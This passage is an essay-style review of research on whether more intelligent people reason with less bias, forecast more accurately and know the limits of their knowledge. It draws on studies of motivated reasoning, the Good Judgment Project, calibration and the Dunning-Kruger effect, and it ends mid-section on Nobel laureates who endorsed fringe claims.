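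Suppose that bans on concealed handguns either lower crime or raise it. Anna thinks there is an 80 percent chance that they lower it, and Ben thinks there is a 20 percent chance. They agree that half of all studies on the subject are sound and give the right answer, and that the other half are so flawed that their answers are no better than a coin toss. A new study then finds that bans lower crime.

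For Anna, the chance of getting this result from a sound study was 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40, and the chance of getting it from a flawed one was 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the study is sound is now

0.40 / (0.40 + 0.25) ≈ 62 percent.

For Ben, a sound study was much less likely to find this, so his figure is

0.10 / (0.10 + 0.25) ≈ 29 percent.

Anna and Ben both started out giving the study a 50 percent chance of being sound. Anna now trusts it more and Ben trusts it less, although neither wants a particular answer. If a researcher asked them to grade the study, their grades would differ in the way that psychologists usually take as a sign of motivated reasoning.

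Their beliefs about the bans nevertheless move in the same direction. If bans lower crime, a study will find that they do 75 percent of the time. If bans raise crime, a study will wrongly find that they lower it 25 percent of the time. Anna's belief that bans lower crime should therefore rise from 80 to 92 percent, and Ben's from 20 to 43 percent. This narrows the gap between their beliefs about the policy from 60 to 49 percentage points, even though they disagree more about the study.

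This argument defends some of what looks like bias, but only if people use their prior belief once. Ben's 43 percent already allows for the possibility that the study is flawed. If he first lowers his confidence in the study to 29 percent because of his prior belief, and then uses that lower figure to update his view of the bans, he will end up at 31 percent instead. A person who does this with every unwelcome study will learn much too slowly. The prior belief must also rest on evidence, and a belief absorbed from friends or a party may not.

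The argument applies less obviously to the skin-cream task, where people had to say what the table showed. A belief about guns cannot change which of two percentages is higher. But people who aren't sure of their arithmetic can reasonably treat an implausible answer as a sign of a mistake and check it again. They would then check unwelcome answers more than welcome ones, which Kahan and colleagues attribute to group loyalty. *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* therefore raises a fair question. If more numerate people also relied more on their prior beliefs, they could disagree more even if they were no more partisan.

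Expectations may have affected people's answers in Kahan's study. People with average political views were 26 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when it showed that the gun ban increased crime than when it showed a decrease. The researchers had not predicted this, and they suggest that many people on both sides expected the ban to fail.

Stagnaro and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations by asking people about their prior beliefs before they saw the table. People were 6 points more likely to answer correctly when the correct answer matched their prior belief. Controlling for prior beliefs reduced the effect of political identity only from 9.3 to 8.1 points, so something besides the measured beliefs was involved. That could be loyalty to one's side, but part of the remaining effect may still reflect prior beliefs, because a few survey questions measure beliefs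 imprecisely and someone's politics may further indicate what they expect.

A better approach is to compare how far each person changed their mind with how far they should have, given the evidence. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) used this kind of benchmark for political beliefs in *Bayesian or biased?* and found that more analytic thinkers ended up closer to it. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people use their reasoning ability mainly to defend their political side.

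### Which prediction fits best

Overall, the evidence favors the prediction that the political gap stays about the same as ability rises. The most representative study found no change, and the studies that found a wider or narrower gap are smaller and contradict each other. But these studies mostly measured numeracy or cognitive reflection, so they are indirect evidence about general intelligence. Samples of the public also include few exceptionally able people.

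The best remaining evidence that the gap grows with ability comes from surveys. Kahan and colleagues cite several in which the people who know most about science are the most divided over climate change and nuclear power. But surveys record opinions people already hold. More knowledgeable people may know better what their party stands for, or may have read more from sources their own side trusts. Either could leave them further apart even if they read a new table of data as fairly as everyone else.

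To separate motive from prior belief, researchers would have to vary them independently. They could invent a policy and show each participant earlier results, chosen at random to be mostly encouraging or mostly discouraging, to set their prior belief. They could then assign people to teams at random and promise half the teams a prize if the policy turns out to work. Because the random assignment provides no information about the policy, any effect of the prize on how people read a new table of results would have to come from motive. Comparing that effect between people of high and low ability would show whether ability makes motivated reasoning worse. A prize is a weak substitute for political loyalty, though, so if the experiment found no effect, Kahan could reasonably reply that the participants had too little at stake.

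## How much intelligence adds to forecasting accuracy

Forecasting accuracy is easier to judge than political bias, because events eventually show who was right, whereas researchers who study bias have to decide what an unbiased answer would look like. Much of the evidence on whether more intelligent people forecast better comes from the Good Judgment Project, Tetlock's team in the US intelligence community's forecasting tournament, which began in 2011.

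### The Good Judgment Project

Five university research groups competed in the tournament, and the Good Judgment Project was the most accurate two years in a row. It recruited volunteers through professional societies, research centers, alumni associations and science blogs. Before starting, the volunteers spent about two hours on psychological tests and a test of political knowledge. Mellers and colleagues analyzed the results of 743 people who took part in both of the first two years and made at least 30 predictions.

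The tournament's sponsor, not the researchers, chose the 199 questions. They included whether Bashar al-Assad would still be president of Syria at the end of January 2012 and whether North Korea would test a nuclear device by April of that year. Questions stayed open for 109 days on average, and forecasters could change their probabilities until a question closed. They learned their Brier scores as questions closed, and leaderboards showed who was doing best.

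The forecasters had an average Brier score of 0.30, better than the 0.53 they would have averaged by giving every possible answer an equal chance. After the first 25 questions had closed, Mellers and colleagues picked out the 100 best and the 100 worst forecasters so far, and the best stayed well ahead for the rest of the two years. If accuracy had been mostly luck, that gap would have disappeared, and intelligence could not have predicted who would do well.

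Forecasters chose which questions to answer, so a person could get a good Brier score by picking easy ones. Mellers and colleagues therefore scored each person relative to everyone else who answered the same question, and used these relative scores in their correlations.

### What predicted accuracy

Negative correlations mean greater accuracy, since lower Brier scores are better.

| Measure | Correlation with Brier score |
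|---|---|
| Raven's matrices | −.23 |
| Combined ability | −.22 |
| Political knowledge | −.22 |
| Actively open-minded thinking | −.10 |
| Training in probability | −.17 |
| Working in a team | −.30 |
| Time spent before forecasting | −.30 |
| Number of forecasts per question | −.49 |

Combined ability, measured by Raven's matrices, Frederick's bat-and-ball test and an extension of that test, accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in forecasting accuracy. If both traits follow a bell curve, about 57 percent of people in the upper half for ability would also be in the upper half for accuracy.

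Political knowledge predicted accuracy as strongly as intelligence did. Scores on the two knowledge tests hardly correlated with Raven's scores (.05 and .08), so knowledge wasn't just a sign of intelligence. Open-mindedness was a weaker predictor. Thinking style had been the best predictor among Tetlock's political experts, but whether these volunteers called themselves foxes or hedgehogs did not reliably predict their accuracy, perhaps partly because the project measured this with a single question.

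Training and teamwork are yes-or-no variables, so their correlations can't be compared directly with those for test scores. If about half the forecasters worked in teams, a correlation of −.30 means that team members were about 0.6 standard deviations more accurate than people who worked alone. Forecasters who scored one standard deviation higher on Raven's matrices were 0.23 standard deviations more accurate. Working in a team therefore made about as much difference as two and a half standard deviations on Raven's matrices. If about half the forecasters were trained, training made about as much difference as one and a half standard deviations.

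The researchers assigned people to teams and training at random, so these differences are better evidence of cause and effect than the correlation with Raven's scores. But team members could share news, arguments and forecasts. Some of their advantage came from using other people's judgment, so it may not mean that their own judgment had improved.

The best predictor of accuracy was how often people updated their forecasts. This partly reflects effort, because someone who returns to a question shortly before it closes has information that nobody had when it opened. More intelligent people updated more often, which accounted for about a third of the relationship between intelligence and accuracy in Mellers and colleagues' statistical model. But intelligence still predicted accuracy even when the researchers counted only each person's first forecast on a question.

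### Correcting for a narrow range of ability

The forecasters were an able and well-educated group, so the correlation of −.22 may understate how much intelligence matters in the general population. Psychologists have a standard correction for restriction of range. Let *r* be the size of the correlation in the sample, and let *u* be the standard deviation of ability in the population divided by its standard deviation in the sample. The corrected correlation is

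*ur* / √(1 + *r*²(*u*² − 1)).

Suppose the spread of ability among the forecasters is two thirds of the spread in the population, so that *u* is 1.5. Then the corrected correlation is

(1.5 × .22) / √(1 + .0484 × 1.25) = .33 / 1.03 ≈ .32.

If the total variance of accuracy in the sample is 1, ability accounts for .22², or about .048, and everything else accounts for .952. In the population, the standard deviation of ability is 1.5 times as large, so ability contributes 1.5² times as much variance, or about .109, while everything else still contributes .952. Ability therefore accounts for .109 out of 1.061, or about 10 percent of the variance, which corresponds to a correlation of .32.

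The two-thirds figure is only an illustration. The forecasters varied considerably in ability, with scores on the short form of Raven's matrices running from 0 to the maximum of 12 and a standard deviation of 2.4. The formula assumes that an extra point of ability improves accuracy by the same amount at every level, and that the forecasters differ from the public only because of selection on ability. But people who forecast foreign elections for two years in their spare time are also unusually interested in world events. Intelligence might help less among people who never read the news, because they would have little information to reason with.

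Correcting for measurement error, with reliabilities of .71 for Raven's matrices and .88 for the Brier scores, raises the correlation from .23 to about .29. Adding the range correction raises it to about .42, or 17 percent of the variance in accuracy. Even on these generous assumptions, most of the differences in accuracy come from something other than what Raven's matrices measure.

### Did practice make ability less important?

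Raven's scores correlated at −.22 with Brier scores on the first 50 questions but only −.10 on the last 50, so the share of variance they accounted for fell from about 5 percent to 1 percent. The fall was unlikely to be due to chance, and Mellers and colleagues found similar results when they compared the first and last 30 or 40 questions.

The researchers tested whether practice can make up for lower ability, and the result is what the fourth view predicts. The forecasters answered an average of 121 questions and received regular feedback, so less able people had time to catch up.

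The comparison can't show that practice is the reason, because other things changed too. The last 50 questions differed from the earlier ones, and some may have depended more on following the news than on reasoning. The project also moved some people into teams at the start of the second year. If less able members relied on their teammates' research, their accuracy would have improved even if their own judgment had not. A stronger test would have new forecasters join near the end and answer the same questions as the experienced ones. If practice is the reason, ability should matter more among the newcomers.

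Practice may explain why ability mattered less as the project went on, but few people get this much practice outside a tournament. Someone facing an unfamiliar kind of question is more like a forecaster at the start of the project, when ability mattered more.

### What less than an hour of training can do

The training taught people to begin with comparison classes, or sets of similar past cases. For example, a trained forecaster asked whether a president will lose office within six months would first check how often presidents in similar positions have lost office that quickly. The course also recommended averaging several estimates and using statistical models where they existed. It warned against errors such as wishful thinking and hindsight bias.

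In the project's experiments, less than an hour of such training made forecasters 6 to 11 percent more accurate than untrained ones. An improvement of this size would lower a Brier score of 0.30 to between 0.27 and 0.28. The gain is modest, but so little training can hardly have made anyone more intelligent. Some of what makes a good forecaster is therefore knowledge that most people in this able group lacked and could learn quickly.

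Intelligence may still play an important role. More intelligent people may be more likely to check how often similar events have happened without being told to, and they may apply that advice better once they have it. In an analysis that accounted for training, teamwork, political knowledge and open-mindedness, intelligence still predicted accuracy almost as well as it did by itself.

### Superforecasters

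After the first year, the project put the most accurate 2 percent of its forecasters into elite teams. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (Mellers, Stone, Murray and colleagues, 2015) reports that these superforecasters stayed highly accurate two years in a row, over hundreds of questions. Some of them must have been lucky, so their accuracy should have moved back toward the average. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026), the same study found that superforecasters could tell 300 days ahead which events would happen as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead.

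The paper gives four explanations for this success, one of which is cognitive ability and thinking style. The others are forecasting-specific skills, motivation, and the advantages of the elite teams. The paper concludes that superforecasters are "partly discovered and partly created".

If accuracy follows a bell curve, superforecasters, the top 2 percent, average about 2.4 standard deviations above the mean in accuracy. Since the correlation between Raven's scores and accuracy is .23, their ability should be .23 × 2.4, or about 0.56, standard deviations above the average forecaster's. That would be a score of about 9.9 out of 12 on the project's short form of Raven's matrices, compared with an average of 8.6 for the forecasters Mellers and colleagues analyzed. Almost three in ten of those forecasters would score higher than the typical superforecaster. This is an estimate, since Mellers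 and colleagues left the superforecasters out of their main analysis, but including them did not change the results.

An agency that hired forecasters by their Raven's scores alone would therefore miss many of the best ones. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) reviews more than 40 ways of identifying skilled forecasters and sorts them into five groups, roughly in order of how well they predict accuracy. Past accuracy comes first, followed by how closely a person's forecasts match the crowd's, then behavior such as updating forecasts. Tests of intelligence, thinking style and personality come fourth, ahead of measures of expertise such as academic degrees.

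One advantage of intelligence tests is that people can take them before making any forecasts. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021) compared traits measured before a forecasting tournament and found that intelligence consistently predicted accuracy.

Accurate forecasters also tend to do well at other quantitative and logical problems, according to a 2017 study by Mellers and others, cited by Atanasov and Himmelstein. We would expect this if a general ability contributes to forecasting. But we can infer little from success at such problems about how fairly the same people judge evidence against their own convictions.

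### The Forecasting Proficiency Test

Identifying superforecasters takes months because researchers have to wait to see whether forecasts come true. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* (Himmelstein, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes a one-hour test meant to identify them faster. The test explains 75 percent of the variance in forecasters' accuracy, which corresponds to a correlation of .87.

That figure reflects more than intelligence. The test includes some real forecasting questions, so it partly uses people's accuracy on some forecasts to predict their accuracy on others. A blog post of the same name by a participant in the Good Judgment Project discusses an earlier version of the test, which explained more than 60 percent of the variance. The cognitive tasks alone explained about 40 percent.

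Even 40 percent is far more than the 5 percent that Mellers and colleagues found for combined ability. *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests* (Merkle, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) reports similarly strong results from the same research project. In the first study, 170 people recruited on Facebook spent more than an hour and a half on cognitive tests and made 15 forecasts about economics, politics and entertainment. Their overall test scores correlated at −.71 with forecasting error. In a larger study, with 1,194 people and 36 questions, the correlation was −.67, which means test scores accounted for about 45 percent of the variance in forecasting error.

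Restriction of range is unlikely to explain the whole difference. For the correction to turn .22 into .67, the spread of ability in the Good Judgment Project would have to be only about a quarter of the spread in the population. Part of the difference comes from the tests. Mellers and colleagues used a few short ones, whereas Merkle and colleagues combined 20 scores, and a total over many tests contains less random error. Merkle and colleagues also went beyond intelligence tests by including tasks on updating probabilities in response to new evidence, reading graphs and applying decision rules.

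The forecasting was also more like a test than it was in the Good Judgment Project, where forecasters had weeks to research a question and could correct an early mistake. For every question, people had to state several points of a probability distribution for the future value of a number that changes over time. Someone who misunderstood this format or rushed would probably do badly on both the forecasts and the cognitive tests.

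The results for one task that takes two or three minutes support this explanation. The task measures denominator neglect, the tendency to treat 9 chances in 100 as better than 1 in 10 because 9 is more than 1. In the first study, scores on it had a correlation of more than .5 with forecasting accuracy. Few people who follow world politics closely would make this mistake, so the task is probably better at identifying people who are careless or weak with numbers than at finding future superforecasters. Merkle and colleagues found that their tests generally revealed more about people of below-average ability than about the most able. According to the blog post, the Forecasting Proficiency Test is also better at identifying the worst forecasters than the best.

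The large correlations are therefore good evidence that cognitive ability matters a lot when people with a wide range of ability make numerical forecasts, but weaker evidence that the most intelligent people forecast much better than the merely bright.

### Is there a forecasting skill beyond intelligence?

Himmelstein, Zhu and colleagues report that sensitivity to base rates and skill at Bayesian reasoning predict accuracy after controlling for traditional measures of general intelligence. This supports Stanovich's claim that intelligence tests miss part of rational thinking. It also fits the success of the training, which taught people to check how often similar events happen.

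But controlling for an intelligence test is not the same as controlling for intelligence, because every test measures it with error. Suppose forecasting accuracy depends only on intelligence and luck. Accuracy has a correlation of .70 with true intelligence, and so do Raven's matrices and a test of Bayesian reasoning, which measures nothing but intelligence and random error. Each test will then correlate at .70 × .70 = .49 with accuracy and at .49 with the other test. After controlling for Raven's matrices, the correlation between Bayesian reasoning and accuracy will be

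(.49 − .49 × .49) / (1 − .49²) ≈ .33.

In this example, the Bayesian reasoning test would appear to measure a separate skill even though no such skill exists. Including several intelligence tests reduces the problem but does not remove it. The concern is realistic because in Merkle and colleagues' first study, Raven's scores correlated at .45 and .48 with the two versions of the Bayesian task, and at .58 with both versions of the denominator task.

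The training experiments are better evidence for a separate skill, because they changed what people knew without changing their intelligence. Researchers could also teach Bayesian reasoning to a random half of a group and check whether those whose reasoning improved most became better forecasters. If intelligence alone explained the correlation, teaching the skill would not improve forecasts.

### AI forecasters

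Language models have become more accurate forecasters as they have become more capable, but this is weak evidence about people, because developers have also given their forecasting bots better tools and data. *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024) introduced ForecastBench, which compares models with members of the public and superforecasters. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best models had probably caught up with the superforecasters. *Not So Fast*, from Good Judgment, an organization that represents superforecasters, objects that the human forecasts date from 2024. In September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting contest, for the first time, though Hindustan Times cautions that the human entrants were not necessarily the world's best.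 Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of the ten best bots trailed professional forecasters by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 but by only 0.26 points in summer 2026, which is statistically a tie. *Tetlock Among the Machines*, a post by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, argues that AI's judgment is generally worse than people's and that its main advantage is doing a week's research in half an hour, a far greater gain in speed than a higher IQ gives a person.

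## Whether more intelligent people know the limits of their knowledge

More intelligent forecasters tend to have better Brier scores, but this doesn't show that they know the limits of their knowledge better, because knowing more also improves the score. Being right more often, having confidence that matches one's accuracy and admitting that one may be wrong are different things. A quiz champion may be just as sure of her wrong answers as of her right ones. Someone who says "I could be wrong" about everything admits that he is fallible but shows no insight into where his mistakes are.

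### Separating knowledge from self-knowledge

Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976), in *Calibration of Probabilities*, give a formula by the researcher Allan Murphy that splits a squared-error score into parts. It applies to two-option questions where the person picks an answer and states a probability between 50 and 100 percent that it is right. If *c* is the proportion of all answers that are right, the average squared error is

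*c*(1 − *c*) + calibration error − resolution.

The first part depends only on how many answers are right. To find the calibration error, researchers group the answers by stated confidence, square the gap between confidence and the proportion right in each group, and average over all the questions. Resolution measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the average squared gap between each group's proportion right and the overall proportion right, *c*.

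Suppose Carla and David each answer 100 questions, and both say they are 90 percent sure of 50 answers and 60 percent sure of the other 50.

| | Right when 90 percent sure | Right when 60 percent sure | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | 40 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 0.2275 + 0.01 − 0.0225 = 0.215 |
| David | 50 of 50 | 35 of 50 | 0.1275 + 0.01 − 0.0225 = 0.115 |

David's score is almost twice as good, but only because he knows more. Carla is too confident by 10 percentage points at both levels, and David is not confident enough by the same amount, so neither has a better idea than the other of how much they know.

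### Do people who know more know how much they know?

The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff studied this question in a 1977 paper. In two nearly impossible tasks, participants judged whether a European or an Asian child had made a drawing, and predicted from a chart whether a stock would be higher or lower three weeks later. They were right 53 and 47 percent of the time, respectively, and their confidence was unrelated to their accuracy.

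A little knowledge improved calibration. Participants who studied ten handwriting samples labeled as European or American then identified 71 percent of new samples correctly. They were much better calibrated than participants who had studied unlabeled samples, who identified 51 percent correctly.

However, more knowledge did not keep improving calibration. Among 50 graduate students in psychology, the lowest scorers were substantially overconfident on the hardest questions, but the highest scorers were substantially underconfident on the easiest ones. Each group's average confidence was close to its accuracy on questions that were neither very hard nor very easy for that group. The low scorers got 85 percent of the easy questions right, with an average confidence of 82 percent, and the high scorers got 69 percent of the hard questions right, with an average confidence of 71 percent.

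Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found that expertise made no difference to calibration once they allowed for how hard the questions were. The graduate students got 76 percent of the questions right in both psychology and general knowledge, and were equally well calibrated in each. The researchers also compared graduate students with their usual volunteers, mostly undergraduates, on two sets of 73 questions matched so that both groups got about the same proportion right. The graduate students were slightly better calibrated when they said they were 50 or 100 percent sure, but the difference was small compared with the effect of difficulty.

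This is weak evidence about intelligence. The researchers assumed the graduate students were more intelligent because admission was selective, but did not test them. Most of the comparison group were also at university. Matching the questions for difficulty was a strength, however.

### Why hard questions produce overconfidence

Across 16 of these experiments, average accuracy ranged from 43 to 92 percent, while average confidence ranged only from 65 to 86 percent. People lowered their confidence on harder questions, but by less than half as much as their accuracy fell, so they were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones.

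One reason is that people can only judge how difficult a question is by how sure they feel, and some hard questions feel easy. The response scale also contributes. Nobody can state less than 50 percent confidence on a two-option question, so people who are guessing can only overstate their confidence, while people who know every answer can only understate it.

In *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) tested whether knowing about these errors helps people avoid them. They gave 500 questions, such as whether Las Vegas or Miami has more people, to 12 untrained people, 15 people who had practiced with feedback on their calibration, and 8 calibration researchers, including themselves. They classified a question as easy if the two quantities were far apart.

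| | Answers right | Confidence minus accuracy | Calibration error | Sensitivity to difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 68% | +6 points | .0118 | .37 |
| Trained | 67% | −3 points | .0055 | .30 |
| Researchers | 75% | −7 points | .0100 | .60 |

Sensitivity is the rise in confidence from hard to easy questions divided by the rise in accuracy, so perfect sensitivity would be 1. The researchers came closest to 1, but they were all underconfident. They apparently overcorrected because they knew that people are usually overconfident, so their calibration was about as poor as the untrained group's. There were only eight researchers, and two of them designed the study, so this is more a cautionary example than a firm result.

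The effect of difficulty makes it hard to compare the calibration of people of different ability. Suppose two people have the same confidence habits. Both are well calibrated when they get 78 percent of answers right, and both have a sensitivity of .37. On a hard quiz, the more able person gets 78 percent right and looks perfectly calibrated, while the other gets 58 percent right with an average confidence of about 71 percent and looks overconfident. On an easier quiz, the more able person gets 90 percent right with an average confidence of about 82 percent and looks underconfident, while the other gets 78 percent right and looks perfectly calibrated. Researchers who give everyone the same questions could conclude that ability improves calibration or harms it, depending on which quiz they choose.

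### The Dunning-Kruger effect

In 1999 the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning argued that people who lack a skill also lack the means to notice their mistakes. For example, recognizing that a sentence is ungrammatical takes the same knowledge of grammar as writing it correctly. If so, the least able people should overestimate themselves most. Researchers usually test this claim by sorting people into quarters by their scores and comparing each quarter's actual rank with the rank its members give themselves.

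Low scorers can look badly deluded in such a comparison even if they have no special difficulty in noticing mistakes. Suppose that self-placement correlates at .3 with performance, that both have the same spread, and that everyone adds 15 percentile points out of vanity. Then

self-placement = 50 + 15 + 0.3 × (actual percentile − 50).

People in the bottom quarter have an average percentile of 12.5 but place themselves near 54, which is 41 points too high. People in the top quarter average 87.5 but place themselves near 76, 11 points too low. Everyone follows the same rule, so the difference in their errors comes entirely from a weak correlation between estimated and actual percentiles and a shared tendency to think oneself above average. Joachim Krueger and Ross Mueller made this argument in 2002.

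The overestimates could be real even if this argument is right. The correlation could be weak because people know little about their own ability, in which case people in the bottom quarter really do overrate themselves. It could also be weak because test scores are partly luck. Some people in the bottom quarter would then be more able than their scores suggest, and their high opinion of themselves may be justified.

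Data from *Cognitive Abilities, Monitoring Confidence, and Control Thresholds Explain Individual Differences* (Jackson, Kleitman and colleagues, 2016) allow a rough estimate of how much luck weakens the measured link between accuracy and confidence. In the study, 250 psychology students in Sydney attempted 12 of Raven's pattern puzzles and rated their confidence in each answer. They got 57 percent right and were 66 percent confident on average. Given the correlation of .61 between accuracy and confidence, a student who was 10 points more accurate was only about 4.6 points more confident. Correcting for the short test's reliability of .68 raises that to about 6.7 points, if luck on a puzzle does not affect confidence. Luck would then explain about two fifths of the gap between 4.6 and 10 points.

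Researchers can also reduce the role of luck by sorting people on a separate measure. In The Psychologist, a member of the original research group defends the effect by citing a study by Feld and colleagues, who sorted students by their grades in earlier courses and found that the effect was somewhat smaller but still present. That supports the claim that poor performers overrate themselves, but it doesn't show that they are worse at noticing errors, because the formula above would still produce overestimates if everyone's self-knowledge were equally poor.

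### Are low scorers worse at noticing their errors?

Gignac and Zajenkowski (2020) had 929 members of the public take an intelligence test and estimate their own intelligence, to test whether less intelligent people have less insight into their ability. If they do, their estimates should scatter more widely around the general trend. The trend should also be curved, because differences in ability would affect estimates less at the bottom than at the top. Hiller (2023), in *Comment on Gignac and Zajenkowski*, quotes them as concluding that people mispredicted their intelligence to an equal degree at every level.

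Hiller objects to how they converted answers to a question about relative intelligence into IQ points. They spaced the answers evenly, although IQ scores follow a bell curve. Moving from the 50th to the 60th percentile, for instance, is a gain of about 4 IQ points, but moving from the 88th to the 98th is a gain of about 13. Because a test for curvature depends on the spacing of the scale, spacing the answers evenly can hide a curve or create one. This makes the study weaker evidence that less able people have no less insight than others, though it doesn't establish that they have less.

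Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2021), in *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence*, ran a much larger test. About 3,500 people took a 20-question grammar test and a similar number took a logical reasoning test, using questions from the original study. Afterward they estimated how many they had got right. On average, people got 10.2 right on the grammar test and guessed 12.5, and got 9.5 right on the logic test and guessed 10.9.

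The researchers compared two mathematical models of how people make such estimates. In both, people combine the score they expected with their impressions of how each question went. Someone who expected to get 12 right but has a vague impression of getting 6 might reasonably guess 9, so even a rational person will overestimate a low score if they started out optimistic. In the simpler model, everyone is equally likely to misjudge whether an answer was right, while in the other, low scorers misjudge this more often, as Kruger and Dunning proposed.

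The second model fit better in both studies, by a margin far too large to be due to chance but small in practical terms. It reduced the squared error in predicting people's estimates by only about 1 percent for grammar and 1.6 percent for logic. In the best-fitting version for grammar, the chance of misjudging one's own answer falls from 45 percent for someone with no right answers to 35 percent for someone with a perfect score. For logic, it falls from 50 to 35 percent. Low scorers seem to notice fewer of their mistakes, but the simpler model also produces most of their overestimation.

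The two studies' results don't directly contradict each other. Jansen and colleagues analyzed how many questions people thought they had got right on a test they had just taken. Gignac and Zajenkowski asked people to judge their intelligence relative to others, which also requires knowing how intelligent other people are. The first task measures more directly whether people notice their own mistakes, but its grammar and logic questions cover only part of general intelligence.

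Even knowledgeable people have trouble recognizing their wrong answers. *Metaknowledge of Experts Versus Nonexperts* compares experts and nonexperts in climate science, psychological statistics and investment. The experts were less overconfident overall and more confident when they were right. But they were at least as confident in their wrong answers as nonexperts were in theirs. Their resolution, meaning how well their confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones, was similarly low, so their confidence gave little warning of a mistake.

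### Confidence as a trait

Some people are more confident than others across different kinds of tests. Besides Raven's puzzles, the students in Sydney completed number series and word analogies, such as "constellation is to star as archipelago is to island". Those who were more confident on one test tended to be more confident on the others, with correlations of .29 to .42. Confidence ratings also ranked the students more consistently than accuracy scores did, with reliabilities of .84 to .94 compared with .58 to .74.

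Jackson and colleagues estimated latent variables for confidence and fluid reasoning and found that they correlated at .62. More able students were more confident, as they should be, but the two variables shared only 38 percent of their variance. The rest of the variation in confidence presumably reflects other differences between people, such as temperament or past success.

This extra confidence appeared to hurt students' performance on a seven-question version of Frederick's bat-and-ball test. Among students with the same fluid reasoning, the more confident ones did worse, perhaps because they were satisfied with the first answer that came to mind. This finding depends on the statistical model, however. Without any adjustment, more confident students did better, with correlations of .23 to .30. The relationship turned negative only after the researchers controlled for reasoning ability,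 which is so closely related to confidence that their effects are hard to separate.

Knowing one's limits depends mostly on the ability to tell one's right answers from one's wrong ones. Jackson and colleagues point out that earlier studies failed to measure this ability reliably. People are generally more confident when they are right, but tests have not consistently identified which individuals are better at telling the difference. Unreliable measurement would make any correlation between this ability and intelligence look weak, even if the two were closely related. Jansen and colleagues could detect a difference between high and low scorers because they averaged over thousands of people.

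### Intellectual humility

Intellectual humility is psychologists' term for a general recognition that one's beliefs may be wrong and one's knowledge limited. A questionnaire might measure it by asking how strongly people agree that they could be mistaken about things that matter to them. This is a doubtful measure, because people who don't notice their own arrogance will describe themselves as humble, while people who do notice it may rate themselves as less humble even though they know themselves better.

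A correlation between such self-ratings and intelligence would be difficult to interpret. More intelligent people might rate themselves as humbler because they are, or because they see more easily which answer sounds admirable. They might also justifiably rate themselves as less humble because they are wrong less often. Earlier evidence also gives reason to doubt self-ratings. People who describe themselves as open-minded don't show less myside bias, and in research on the bias blind spot, more able people thought, with little justification, that they were less biased than others.

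Jackson and colleagues also gave their students a standard personality questionnaire. The students' answers had no meaningful relationship with their confidence or decisions on the tests, which shows that how people describe themselves can be a poor predictor of what they do. The questionnaire did not measure humility specifically.

Behavioral tasks avoid some of these problems because they let researchers observe whether people act on their doubts. In one of Jackson and colleagues' tasks, students memorized the symptoms of four forms of a fictional virus and then diagnosed 16 patients. For each diagnosis, they stated their confidence and chose whether to treat the patient or order a blood test. The researchers used these choices to estimate how confident each student had to be before treating someone, and the average was 53 percent. Students who required more confidence in this task also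 tended to require more in a similar task about investments, with a correlation of .40.

Students with better fluid reasoning did not require more confidence before treating a patient. The correlation was −.19, which could be due to chance. But requiring more confidence is not always wiser. If treating a correctly diagnosed patient saves one life, and so does ordering a blood test for a misdiagnosed one, a well-calibrated student should treat whenever their confidence is above 50 percent. A student who waits for 90 percent will lose more patients. The task also partly measures attitudes to risk, since students who required more confidence also chose fewer risky gambles.

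The calibration researchers in the 1980 study were cautious about their answers and would probably have scored well on a humility questionnaire, but they doubted too many answers that were right. To know their limits, people have to doubt the answers they get wrong, which takes more than a general willingness to doubt themselves.

### What a decisive test would require

None of these studies measures how self-knowledge differs between very able and exceptionally able people. A good study could start from Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's matched sets of questions, but measure intelligence directly, using a test hard enough to distinguish an IQ of 120 from one of 145. Only about 1 person in 740 scores above 145, so researchers would have to seek such people out.

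A computer could adjust the difficulty of the questions so that everyone gets about 75 percent right. More able participants would then answer harder questions, and differences in calibration would no longer reflect how easy the test was for them. The intelligence test has to be separate from the questions used to measure calibration, because otherwise lucky guesses would make someone look both more intelligent and less overconfident.

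Each person would also have to answer several hundred questions. Lichtenstein and colleagues simulated a badly calibrated person who says 20 percent when the right figure is 35, and 80 percent when it is 70. On a 100-question test, that person could have up to a 50 percent chance of appearing perfectly calibrated. Researchers should draw the questions at random from a large pool, because a few deceptive ones can make anyone look overconfident. Lichtenstein and colleagues give the example of asking whether potatoes are native to Ireland or Bolivia. People who have always heard of Irish potatoes may confidently choose Ireland.

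Researchers could measure whether people admit that they may be wrong by letting them skip a question for a small guaranteed payment, or change an answer after reading an argument against it. Some of the arguments should be sound and others misleading, so that people who give in to every objection don't score well. The test should also cover both subjects in which participants have a reputation to defend and subjects far from their own work, since someone who knows the limits of their knowledge in one field may not know them in another.

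## Eminent scientists who endorsed fringe claims outside their field

Several Nobel Prize winners have confidently defended claims that specialists in the relevant field rejected. People who win the prize in physics, chemistry or medicine have shown exceptional ability at least once, in work that other scientists could check, although the prize is not an intelligence test. These cases are evidence that such ability does not protect a person's judgment in every field.

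### Linus Pauling and vitamin C

Linus Pauling won the 1954 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for his research on the chemical bond, and later the Peace Prize. *Nobelists Gone Wild* (Lilienfeld, Basterfield and colleagues, 2021) describes how doctors diagnosed him with a kidney disease in 1941. He adopted a low-protein, salt-free diet and took vitamin supplements, and when he improved he credited the supplements. But the diet could have helped him, or the disease could have eased on its own.

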